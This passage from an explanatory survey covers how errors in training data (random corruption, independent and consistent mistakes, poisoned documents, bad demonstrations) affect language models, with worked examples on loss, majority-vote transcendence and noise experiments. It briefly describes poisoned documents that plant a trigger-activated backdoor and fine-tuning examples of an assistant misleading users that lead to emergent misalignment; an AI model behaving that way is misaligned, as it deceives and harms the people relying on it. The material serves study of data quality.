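# How Errors in Training Data Affect What Language Models Believe and Do

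## The assumption that bad data makes bad models, and how it can be tested

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, using patterns it learned from an enormous amount of existing text. This training data comes mostly from the web, but also includes books, code and scientific papers. It contains many mistakes, including misremembered dates, popular myths, garbled pages and lies. Anyone who builds or relies on a model has reason to ask how much those mistakes matter.

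The usual assumption is "garbage in, garbage out". Programmers already used the idea in the 1950s as a reminder that a computer cannot turn bad numbers into good results. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a common belief that data quality determines the quality of a language model, because a network should reflect the distribution of its training text. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) treats data quality as fundamental to a model's success and safety. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) list garbage in, garbage out among the causes of models' false statements, but do not analyze it formally because they consider it self-evident.

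Stated precisely, the assumption is that if a fraction ε of the training text on a subject is wrong, then a fraction c·ε of the model's answers on that subject will be wrong, for some constant c. Doubling the errors in the data would then double the errors in the output. Few people would endorse this exact formula, but much ordinary reasoning about data relies on it. It implies that a thousand wrong documents do the same harm whether they contradict one another or all repeat one lie, that ten wrong documents among millions do almost none, and that any harm is limited to the subject of those documents.

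### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and errors can enter at any of them.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the largest. The developers cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) write in *Controllable AI* that a model acquires most of its general capabilities during pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models on six openly released models, puts pretraining for the largest of them at 15.1 trillion tokens. Machines wrote a large part of that text, so not all the errors in a modern corpus come from people.

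Many developers then continue the same prediction task on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, a phase called midtraining. For the largest K2-Horizon model, this collection was about 1.9 trillion tokens. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final stages. Continual pretraining uses the same prediction task to train a finished model on new text. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) explains that developers do this to keep a model current and widen its coverage, and that newly collected text inevitably mixes verified facts with speculation, error and coordinated misinformation.

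Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples, usually questions with sample answers. The arithmetic of the training hardly changes, but the examples now demonstrate how the model should respond. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of imitating text. A scoring system rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. The score may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Amo Alonso and Pavone place reinforcement learning last, but the K2 Team ran it on the largest model before a final round of fine-tuning.

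An error in the training data can be a false sentence on a web page, a bad answer in a demonstration, or a wrong score.

### What the training loss fits

The quantity that pretraining drives down is the next-token loss:

L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, xₜ for the token at position t, and E for the average over the training text. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This loss is close to zero if the model gave that token a probability near one, and large if the probability was near zero.

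Nothing in the formula refers to truth. Take a small falsehood that Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used in their research: that cakes bake at 450°F, when the standard temperature is 350°F (about 177°C). Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 pages with the sentence "Bake the cake at …", of which 800 continue with 350°F and 200 with 450°F. A model that gives probability q to 350°F and 1 − q to 450°F has an average loss of

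−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

and a line of calculus puts the minimum at q = 0.8, where the loss is about 0.50. A model that was 99 per cent sure of the right temperature would have a loss of about 0.93. By the only standard that pretraining applies, the better-informed model is worse.

The same holds in general. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider k sources that each answer according to their own probabilities and contribute equally to the data. The model with the lowest possible loss is the plain average of them:

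f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

where fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that source i gives answer y to question x. The sources' knowledge and their mistakes go into the average on equal terms. Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data and a model that can fit anything, which no real model satisfies, but Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect something close. If scaling some of a model's probabilities up or down would lower the loss, then training has not yet reached its minimum, and it will tend to make that adjustment. A pretrained model's probabilities should therefore roughly match frequencies.

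This is the best argument for "garbage in, garbage out", and it is a good one. In the cake example, one in five answers sampled from the fitted model will be wrong. But the answers users read can differ from the fitted distribution for several reasons. Developers can lower the sampling temperature, a setting that shifts probability towards the likeliest answer until, near zero, the model always picks it. The model also rarely meets a question in exactly the words of its training text, so it has to generalise from many documents at once, and some errors may generalise better than others. Later stages of training can also undo some of what the model copied in pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues mention common misconceptions and conspiracy theories as examples.

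### Five kinds of error

Keep the thousand pages, and keep the number of wrong ones at two hundred. They could have gone wrong in quite different ways.

Scanning software may misread the numbers in a document, turning "350" into "3S0" on one page and a row of symbols on the next. This is random corruption, which is damage from a process that takes no account of what the text means. Krestnikov (2026) imitated it in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by replacing each name in paragraphs from Wikipedia with a random name of the same type, so that "France" might become "Peru" in one place and "Norway" in another.

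Or perhaps two hundred home cooks misremembered, one writing 325, another 400, another 375. These are independent mistakes, made by people who aim at the right answer and miss it in their own ways. Zhang and colleagues describe the simplest version as a "noisy" expert, who gives a random answer with probability ρ and otherwise gives one of the best available. Mathematically, this version looks just like random corruption, but real people's mistakes are seldom so evenly scattered.

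Consistent mistakes follow a single rule or repeat a single wrong answer, as popular myths do. For example, a misprint in one popular conversion table would lead two hundred recipe sites to all give 450°F. Krestnikov also made a consistent version of the Wikipedia paragraphs by changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", so the text is false but doesn't contradict itself.

Somebody might also have written the two hundred pages on purpose. Planted documents, also called poisoned documents, often agree with one another as consistent mistakes do, but an author has chosen the claim, the wording and the number of copies. Churina and colleagues prepared such a set about ice hockey, in which an encyclopedia entry, a news story, a social media caption, a forum post and an academic paragraph all call the puck a ball. A planted document can also set up a backdoor by pairing unwanted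 behaviour with a trigger, such as a rare phrase, so that the behaviour appears only when the trigger is in the prompt.

Demonstrations of bad conduct can affect a model without teaching it any false facts. Suppose the two hundred items are fine-tuning examples in which a user asks for help with a cake and the assistant recommends a setting that will ruin it. Each example contains a wrong number and also shows an assistant misleading the person it is supposed to help. A model may learn either the number or the behavior. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow examples like these lead to harmful or dishonest conduct in general.

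Each case has two hundred bad items, so the proportional assumption predicts the same damage in each. We can test this by keeping the number of errors fixed, changing their kind, and seeing whether the damage changes. Krestnikov's main experiments do this with mathematics problems. Each problem appears exactly twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and only the structure of the wrong solutions varies. A model that merely reproduced frequencies would put half of its probability on the correct solution, so any other share suggests that something besides counting is involved, or that the measurement is flawed.

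Such tests also need a comparison model trained on clean text. Kalai and colleagues prove that the pretraining objective leads to some errors even when the data contain none, because some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern a model could learn. Without the comparison, an experimenter would blame the bad data for mistakes that would have happened anyway.

### Three ways to measure what a model learned

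Researchers often describe the outcome in terms of what a model "believes", meaning a stable preference for one claim over its rivals. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) explicitly uses the word as a working shorthand, without claiming that models literally hold beliefs. The preference can show up in three places.

The most obvious thing to test is the model's output, by asking it questions and reading the answers. A model may have learned little more than a particular wording, so Churina and colleagues ask about each fact in ten formats, including a direct question, a sentence to complete, a true-or-false item and a multiple-choice list. They then sort the answers into correct, poisoned (matching the planted claim) and ambiguous. Every study needs to examine output because it is what users see, but output is a coarse measure of how strongly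 a model favours an answer. With the sampling temperature near zero, a model that barely favours 350°F gives the same reply as one that is almost certain of it. A model can also give a false answer without having learned a false claim. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, a model playing Aristotle will deny that the Earth orbits the Sun.

A finer measure skips the reply and compares the probabilities behind it:

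ΔLL = log p(true answer | prompt) − log p(false answer | prompt)

This is the log-likelihood difference. It is positive when the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one and negative when the reverse holds, and its size shows how far apart the two probabilities are as a ratio. For a model that had fitted the thousand cake pages perfectly, ΔLL would be ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so shorter answers tend to get higher probabilities, as Krestnikov points out. The two answers should therefore be similar in length. Comparing only two answers can also mislead when the error could have taken many forms.

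Neither measure shows whether the model would act on the claim. Slocum and colleagues therefore propose three criteria for "belief depth".

Generality is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. To find out whether a model has absorbed the 450°F claim, researchers ask it, without mentioning the claim, to write code for a smart oven, discuss temperature-related safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs.

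Robustness is how well a belief holds up when challenged. To test it, the experimenters tell the model that its recent training included something false and that it should answer from common sense, ask it to find the mistake in a passage that assumes the claim is true, or have a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Sturgeon and colleagues use a shorter version, in which they present the claim as the model's own statement and reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

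The remaining criterion is internal representation. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, the activations. A truthfulness probe is a simple classifier that learns to separate true statements from false ones by looking only at those numbers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, define it as follows:

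p(true) = σ( w · (h − μ) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations at the last token of the statement, μ is the average of these lists over the training examples, and w is a set of weights that the probe learns from statements already known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Once the probe works on those statements, researchers apply it to the claim being studied. Slocum and colleagues count a false claim as having taken hold only if the probe classifies the false claim as true and the real fact as false.

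Probes are useful, but their results are easy to over-interpret. Poulis and colleagues stress that the weights depend on the layer, the type of task and the wording of the prompt. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cautions that a probe that handles plain factual statements may fail on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. *Not One Belief* (2026) notes that a probe can also learn the sorting task itself instead of revealing what the model encodes. Sturgeon and colleagues allow that their probe may track how coherent or how likely a statement is. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A probe alone cannot establish use, because the model may never use what the probe finds, so there is good reason to run probes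 alongside the behavioural tests.

The measures can easily disagree about one model and one fact. In an example with invented figures, a model trained on a modest number of pages recommending 450°F is asked how hot the oven should be for a cake. It gives probability 0.60 to "It depends on the recipe", 0.20 to "450°F" and 0.04 to "350°F". With the sampling temperature near zero, it replies that it depends on the recipe, which an output test classifies as ambiguous. The log-likelihood difference is ln 0.04 − ln 0.20, or about −1.61, so by this measure the model favors the false answer, which is five times as likely as the true one. But when the experimenters ask for the smart-oven program, the model sets the default to 350°F. When they attribute the 450°F claim to the model and ask whether it is sure, it retracts the claim. The probe also classifies the claim as false. By the standard of depth,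 the model has hardly absorbed the falsehood.

The depth tests can also give conflicting results. A model might use 450°F in the oven program but immediately identify the temperature when the experimenters ask it to find the mistake in a recipe.

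## How independent mistakes cancel out

When home cooks misremember an oven temperature, each in a different way, a model that learns from all their pages can still give the right temperature more reliably than any one of them. Zhang and colleagues call this "transcendence" and worked out that it depends on how the model turns its probabilities into an answer and on whether the same mistakes recur in the data.

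### Why a perfect copy cannot beat the best source

Zhang and colleagues call their k sources experts, written f₁ to fₖ, and score each answer y to a question x with a reward r(x, y). In the simplest case it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward R(f) of an expert or a model f is just its accuracy on the test questions. A model f̂ transcends its sources if

R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

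This is a demanding standard, because the model has to beat the best of the experts and not just a typical one.

Since the model with the lowest loss is the average of the experts, f̄, its reward is the average of theirs:

R(f̄) = (1/k) · Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

If three cooks are right 90, 60 and 30 per cent of the time, a model that samples from their average will be right 60 per cent of the time. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so a model that reproduces the distribution can't be more accurate than the best expert. This is the paper's Proposition 1, and "garbage in, garbage out" is correct for such a model. The proof assumes that every expert answers every question equally often. Experts who write mostly about what they know can raise the average itself.

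### Picking the likeliest answer is a vote

Sampling at a temperature of 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature T, the usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(y′)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. At T = 0.5 the rule squares the probabilities, so an answer that was twice as likely as its rival becomes four times as likely. Always choosing the leading answer, as a model does when T is near zero, is called greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their proofs, but it has the same limit at zero.

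Greedy decoding adds up the probabilities that all the experts give each answer and picks the answer with the largest total. If every expert always gives one fixed answer to a question, this is the same as counting votes. Zhang and colleagues call it a majority vote, although an answer can win with less than half of the total.

Their Proposition 2 connects this vote to ordinary sampling. Greedy decoding beats the best expert if and only if sampling also does so at every temperature below some threshold. The remaining question is when the right answer wins the vote.

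An average of experts can favour the correct answer even when no single expert does. In an invented example, the correct temperature is 350°F. One cook says 350°F 40 per cent of the time and 375°F the other 60 per cent. Another says 350°F 40 per cent of the time and 325°F the other 60 per cent. Greedy decoding applied to either cook alone would be wrong every time. Their average gives 40 per cent to 350°F and 30 per cent to each of the wrong temperatures, so greedy decoding applied to the average is right every time.

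A single expert is also enough, provided that its mistakes are random. Proposition 3 concerns the "noisy" expert, who guesses with probability ρ:

f_ρ(y | x) = ρ/|Y| + (1 − ρ) · f*(y | x)

Here |Y| is the number of possible answers and f* is an ideal expert who always gives a best one. Suppose there are 20 possible answers, only one of them right, and ρ is 0.9, so an expert guesses at random nine times out of ten and otherwise gives the right answer. The right answer then has a probability of 0.9/20 + 0.1, or 0.145, and each wrong answer has a probability of 0.045. This expert is wrong more than 85 per cent of the time, but greedy decoding still picks the right answer every time. The same is true for any ρ below 1, because random guessing adds the same probability to every answer, so the right one remains the most probable.

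The same arithmetic applies if ten experts each know a different tenth of a subject and guess at the rest. On any question, one expert knows the answer and nine guess, so the right answer again has a probability of 0.145 and each wrong one 0.045. If the test covers the subject evenly, each expert scores 14.5 per cent and the greedy model scores 100 per cent.

### Forty right and sixty wrong

Suppose that 100 documents answer a question, 40 of them correctly, and that a model has fitted them perfectly. The other 60 might spread evenly over 20 wrong answers, with three documents for each. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the right answer is then

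40² / (40² + 20 · 3²) = 1600/1780 ≈ 0.90

Or all 60 might repeat the same wrong answer, and the result is

40² / (40² + 60²) = 1600/5200 ≈ 0.31

| How the model chooses | Right, if the errors spread over 20 answers | Right, if all 60 errors agree |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | about 90% | about 31% |
| Temperature 0.25 | about 99.9% | about 16% |
| Greedy | always | never |

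At a temperature of 1, only the number of wrong documents matters. Lowering the temperature helps if those documents give different wrong answers and hurts if they give the same one.

Under greedy decoding, the model gives the answer that the most documents share, so the total number of wrong documents hardly matters. If 39 of the 60 wrong documents share an answer and the rest scatter, the model is always right, but if 41 share it, the model is always wrong. Even if 90 of the 100 documents are wrong, the model is always right as long as no single wrong answer appears more than nine times. The model's error rate is therefore not a constant multiple of the error rate in the documents.

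The example assumes that the documents split exactly 40 to 60, but real documents are a sample, and an unlucky sample can put a wrong answer ahead. The mathematics of this problem goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes his result for a group voting on a question with two possible answers. If the voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right increases as the group grows, and approaches 1.

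*Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends the theorem to questions with many possible answers. Each voter only has to be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, so each can be right much less than half the time. List and Goodin calculated that when each voter picks the right option with probability 0.4 and the three wrong ones with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the right option wins outright 51 per cent of the time with 11 voters, 87 per cent with 101, and 98 per cent with 301. Far more voters are needed when the right option's lead is slim. If its probability is 0.34 and each of two wrong options has probability 0.33, it wins outright only 49 per cent of the time even with 1,001 voters.

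### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where ratings measure skill. They started from about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023, and trained small models of 50 million parameters to predict the written record of each game, one character at a time. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. None of them received the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

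At a temperature of 0.001, which is close to greedy decoding, the models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, they no longer outperformed those players, as Proposition 1 predicts.

The improvement came from a small share of the positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each possible move in 100 games played by the model limited to 1000. Low temperature raised that chance by about two percentage points on average, from 37.8 to 39.95 per cent, but in some positions the gain was more than five points. At low temperature, the model also chose Stockfish's preferred move about 30 per cent of the time, up from 23. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then make one terrible move. If different players make different mistakes in the same position,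 the good move is still the most common choice.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players disagreed too little. A 1000-rated player may play much like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the same may not be true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. To check, they looked at positions that came up more than 100 times and found that players' moves varied less in the data with higher rating limits. This fits their explanation but is fairly indirect evidence, because such common positions occur mainly in the opening and the endgame, and players can vary their moves without making independent mistakes. The model's failure to outplay its players could also reflect a ceiling on how well such a small model can play without seeing the board.

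An earlier project found the same effect. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine models that imitate players rated from 1100 to 1900, and report that each plays above the level of the people it imitates. They compare playing the 1100 model to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. According to the project's code page, *maia chess*, the models always play the same move in a given position, so they don't sample moves at random.

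But mistakes that many players make are predictable, and a vote preserves them. When a person makes a terrible move, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. Anderson and colleagues also show a tempting wrong move that the models predict for players rated up to about 1500.

Games against people show both the effect and its limits. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) reports on 7,483 fast Lichess games between several chess models and 2,412 people. The paper's own model, Allie, adjusts to its opponent's rating, and one version samples its moves at a temperature of 1. Against players rated around 1100, this version performed at 1134, close to the level it was imitating. Maia performed at 1251 against similar opponents. The two models differ in more than how they choose moves, so this is only a rough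 check on the theory.

Against opponents rated around 2500, both models performed at a rating of only about 2140. The strongest version of Maia had learned from players rated around 1900, so it still played better than its sources. That is slight evidence against the idea that better players' mistakes are too similar to cancel. Allie was meant to imitate 2500-rated players and fell clearly short. It reached 2528 only when the researchers let it search ahead through possible moves. A vote can remove scattered blunders, but it involves none of the calculation that a strong player does during a game.

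### A hundred unreliable experts on an invented world

Researchers can't control how chess players' mistakes overlap. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing both the facts and the experts. They built a knowledge graph, a network whose points are entities such as people and places, and whose links are each a fact about two entities. It had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, and all the names were made up. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 whose pretraining data could not have included any of these facts.

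The researchers gave each simulated expert its own copy of the graph and introduced errors into each copy independently. To create an error, they replaced one of a fact's two entities with another of the same type, such as one country with another. For the least reliable experts, each fact had a 20 per cent chance of staying correct. Each expert's paragraphs stated facts from its copy, in sentences like "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." To test the model, the researchers removed the name at the end of a true sentence and counted the model's completion as correct only if it matched that name exactly.

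With 100 of these experts, the model completed more than 80 per cent of the facts correctly under greedy decoding, even though most of what it had read was false. At a temperature of 1, the same trained model's accuracy stayed near 20 per cent, about the same as that of its sources.

The number of experts also mattered. Abreu and colleagues used it as a stand-in for how independent the errors were, because with more experts, the wrong answers to each question were spread more evenly. Every training set contained 10 million paragraphs, so each expert wrote fewer of them when there were more experts.

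A handful of sources isn't enough. Suppose each expert is right 20 per cent of the time, no two ever make the same mistake, and chance settles any ties. A vote between two experts is then no more accurate than one expert, because chance decides whenever they disagree. A vote among five is right about 34 per cent of the time, among ten about 65 per cent, and among twenty about 93 per cent. With so many possible wrong answers, even two or three experts who agree are probably right, but the group has to be large enough to make such agreement likely.

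There is also some evidence from ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues asked several language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that lower temperatures improved the answers. This suggests that the benefit of low temperatures isn't limited to chess, but it doesn't show that the models outperformed their sources, because nobody measured how well the people who wrote the training text would have done.

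### What the vote requires

Errors have to be uncorrelated to cancel out. Even people who have never met can make the same error, as two hundred cooks might if they all used the misprinted conversion table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that people's judgements are statistically independent just because they don't influence one another, since shared evidence and shared ways of thinking can mislead them all. Abreu and colleagues concede that this is common in practice, because non-experts often have the same misconceptions about a topic. Models can also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent.

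Copying also makes a majority vote less reliable. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, model a large group in which most people repeatedly imitate one another and a few stubborn members never change their minds. If two stubborn members hold the right answer and one holds the wrong one, each ordinary member is right 67 per cent of the time and the majority is right 75 per cent of the time. Adding more ordinary members doesn't raise the majority's accuracy above 75 per cent, whereas the majority of a large group of independent voters, each right 67 per cent of the time, would almost certainly be right. Websites copy from one another too, so a thousand pages may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

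Even many independent sources can't help with a question that none of them addresses. The theory assumes that every test question could also have appeared in the training data. This assumption fits chess poorly, because almost every position after about the fifteenth move is new. A model can benefit from a vote in these positions only by combining what people did in similar ones. Zhang and colleagues found some sign of this in the model's activations, which reflected who was winning and not just the sequence of moves.

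A correct answer can lose its advantage in numbers when documents word it differently. If 40 correct documents express an answer in ten different ways, with four documents for each, the model may favor a wrong answer that appears five times in identical words unless it treats the correct versions as equivalent. The knowledge-graph experiment avoided this problem because all its experts used the same sentence patterns.

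Low temperature removes errors from knowledge already in the data, but Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence that it produces solutions a human expert could not have devised.

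## What random corruption of text, labels and rewards costs

Much of the early evidence on random errors comes from image classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to name what a picture shows. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained one on handwritten digits with 100 randomly labelled images added for every correctly labelled one, and it still named more than 90 per cent of the test digits correctly. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) notes that many researchers expected noise to do serious harm because deep networks can memorise noisy training data perfectly. The paper proves that if errors are spread evenly over K classes, certain networks can still approach the best possible accuracy, given enough data, as long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are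 wrong. For ten digits the limit is 90 per cent, and the mixture with 100 random labels is just below it. Of every 101 images of a seven, about 11 are labelled 7 and about 10 carry each of the other labels, so the correct label is still the most common.

### Gibberish in the pretraining text

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, researchers at Peking University trained several copies of GPT-2, each with 124 million parameters, on about 8 billion tokens of web text. They mixed in sequences of random tokens, which made up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the data, and measured the next-token loss on clean text. The loss rose by 0.2 per cent with 5 per cent noise and by about 1 per cent with 20 per cent noise. The gap was even smaller when they compared models that had trained on the same amount of clean text.

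The damage is so small because gibberish is easy to recognise. A model can predict one thing after a run of random tokens and another after the start of a recipe, so the noise need not change its predictions about real text. The researchers' proof relies on this distinction by assuming that no passage of noise occurs in the clean data. In practice, the noise still takes up training time and a little of the model's capacity. It takes up little capacity because it contains hardly anything to learn, and the loss on it fell very slowly during training.

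To test whether the models had become less useful, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal features to sort newsgroup posts by topic and reviews by sentiment. Average accuracy was 71.2 per cent for the model trained on clean data and 71.3 per cent for the one trained with 20 per cent noise.

A model trained on text whose random tokens came mostly from a narrow band of the vocabulary had a lower loss on clean text than a model trained with the same amount of evenly spread noise, but its average accuracy was about 1.4 points lower. The researchers conclude that loss is an incomplete guide to usefulness. This may be true, but the result is weak evidence for it, because the drop in accuracy appeared only with the simplest kind of classifier and disappeared when they used a small neural network.

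### Random tokens in the middle of real text

Peng and Jin (2026) tested GPT-2 under harder conditions in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*. They left the surrounding text in place and replaced individual target tokens, the ones the model has to predict, with random ones. After "Bake the cake at", the target could be any token in the vocabulary, with no sign in the context that an error was coming. They also lengthened the training so that every model received the same amount of correct text. With half of the targets corrupted, the loss on clean test text rose from 2.87 to 3.59.

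Peng and Jin call this 0.72 increase in loss modest, although it means that the model typically gives the right token about half the probability it did before. A model that had learned English just as well from the corrupted text would show almost the same increase. When half of the training targets are random, a model minimizes its training loss by giving half of its probability to the real continuations and spreading the other half over some 50,000 tokens. Halving a probability raises the loss by ln 2, or about 0.69, so nearly all of the increase could come from the model accurately estimating how much of its training text was random.

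If so, the model would still rank the possible continuations in nearly the same order, so greedy decoding would produce much the same text. But sampling at temperature 1 would produce a random token about half the time.

### Why image generators did worse

Peng and Jin ran the same kind of test on image classifiers and on image generators that draw a picture of a requested class, such as "cat". They scored each generator by requesting random classes and having a separate classifier judge whether each picture matched the request.

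| Model and dataset | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with half the labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 94.1% | 40.6% |
| Generator, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 65.2% | 17.0% |
| Classifier, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 95.3% | 85.4% |
| Classifier, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 79.0% | 61.7% |
| Classifier, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 73.8% | 74.8% |

The generators' pictures stayed about as realistic as before but often showed the wrong thing. The slight improvement on ImageNet probably comes from the extra training that Peng and Jin used to keep the number of correct examples constant.

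They offer three reasons for these differences. The first is that random errors partly cancel during training. Each example produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the parameters that would make its target more likely, and training averages the gradients over a batch of examples. Gradients from correct examples tend to point in similar directions, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of examples, N, while gradients from random examples point in scattered directions and their sum grows only with √N. In a simplified batch of 100 examples, half of them random, the correct ones contribute 50 units and the random ones about 7. In a batch twelve times as large, they contribute 600 and about 24.

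Peng and Jin's training difficulties support this account. At the normal batch size, training failed to converge once a third of the targets were wrong. They had to double the batch size at that level and multiply it by twelve when half were wrong. Rolnick and colleagues had also found that label noise has an effect similar to reducing the batch size. The remaining random pushes make the model less confident but, like random guesses in a vote, don't change which answer it prefers.

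Their second reason is that hundreds of preceding words leave few plausible choices for the next one, whereas the label "cat" fits countless pictures. To test this, they trained one model to translate sentences and another to summarise news articles, which are far longer. This time the errors came from a half-trained model, so they were not random. With half the targets wrong, the loss rose by 31.5 per cent for translation and 17.9 per cent for summaries. This fits their explanation, although the two tasks differ in more than input length.

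The third is the amount of correct data. The classifier lost a lot of accuracy on subsets of ImageNet with 10 or 100 classes, but none on the full set of 1.28 million images.

A simpler explanation for much of the gap between generators and classifiers is that a generator samples, while a classifier reports only the most likely class. If half of the pictures labelled "cat" show something else, a generator that copies its data faithfully will draw a cat about half the time. On CIFAR-10, such a generator would have an accuracy of about 47 per cent with half the labels wrong, 63 per cent with a third wrong and 86 per cent with 9 per cent wrong. Peng and Jin measured 40.6, 58 and 84 per cent. The generator thus behaves much as "garbage in, garbage out" predicts, and slightly worse at high noise. GPT-2 may have copied its noise just as faithfully, but Peng and Jin judged it by its loss and not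 by the text it would have produced.

### When a small rise in loss hides more damage

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, replaced whole training sequences with random tokens. In a model with 160 million parameters, 50 per cent noise raised the loss on clean text from 3.627 to 3.818, or about 5 per cent. It also raised perplexity from 405 to 797 on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage and needs the whole passage to do it. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among.

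Perplexity makes any change look bigger, so the fair comparison is between losses. The loss on LAMBADA's final words rose by 0.68, about three and a half times the average rise of 0.19. Most words are easy to guess from the few words before them, so an average over all words can hide a decline on those that depend on distant context. At 10 per cent noise, however, the LAMBADA score did not change, and at 50 per cent noise, accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 60.5 to 58.5 per cent. A model with a billion parameters was more sensitive on LAMBADA, where 15 per cent noise raised its perplexity from 114 to 160.

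Not all of this is the fault of the noise. Each random sequence took the place of a real one, so the model with 50 per cent noise saw half as much English. Guo and colleagues also trained models for twice as long, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. After 20,000 steps with 50 per cent noise, a model had seen as much real text as a clean model sees in 10,000 steps, and its loss was 3.656, close to the clean model's 3.627. Most of the damage to the average loss therefore seems to come from the missing text. (Junk can also crowd out facts, which an average loss shows poorly.)

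The noise itself has some effect. Guo and colleagues found that as training went on, their models increasingly used earlier random tokens to predict later ones, even though the tokens were unrelated. Briefly training the models first on artificial sequences with some structure reduced this tendency and lowered LAMBADA perplexity at 50 per cent noise from 797 to 590.

Random text can also make a training run fail. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into documents and trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, using 20 random seeds for each setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss rose well above its previous minimum and stayed there for at least 600 steps. No run on clean text diverged, but with 5 per cent noise, 15 per cent of the runs of a 35-layer model diverged. Deeper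 models were more likely to diverge, while width made little difference.

This appears to contradict the Peking University results, in which training never collapsed, but those models were small and their noise came from the whole vocabulary. Zhang, Garg and colleagues found that noise was most dangerous when it used only a few distinct tokens, as strings of digits and letters on real web pages do. In such cases, whether training diverges can depend on chance. Of four runs of one model with 15 per cent noise, identical except for the random seed, two diverged and two trained normally.

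### Rewards that carry no information

In reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, errors enter through the checker, which compares each answer with a stored one or runs the program on some tests. In the most common method, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, and each answer receives a reward r of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then uses the advantage

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

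and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

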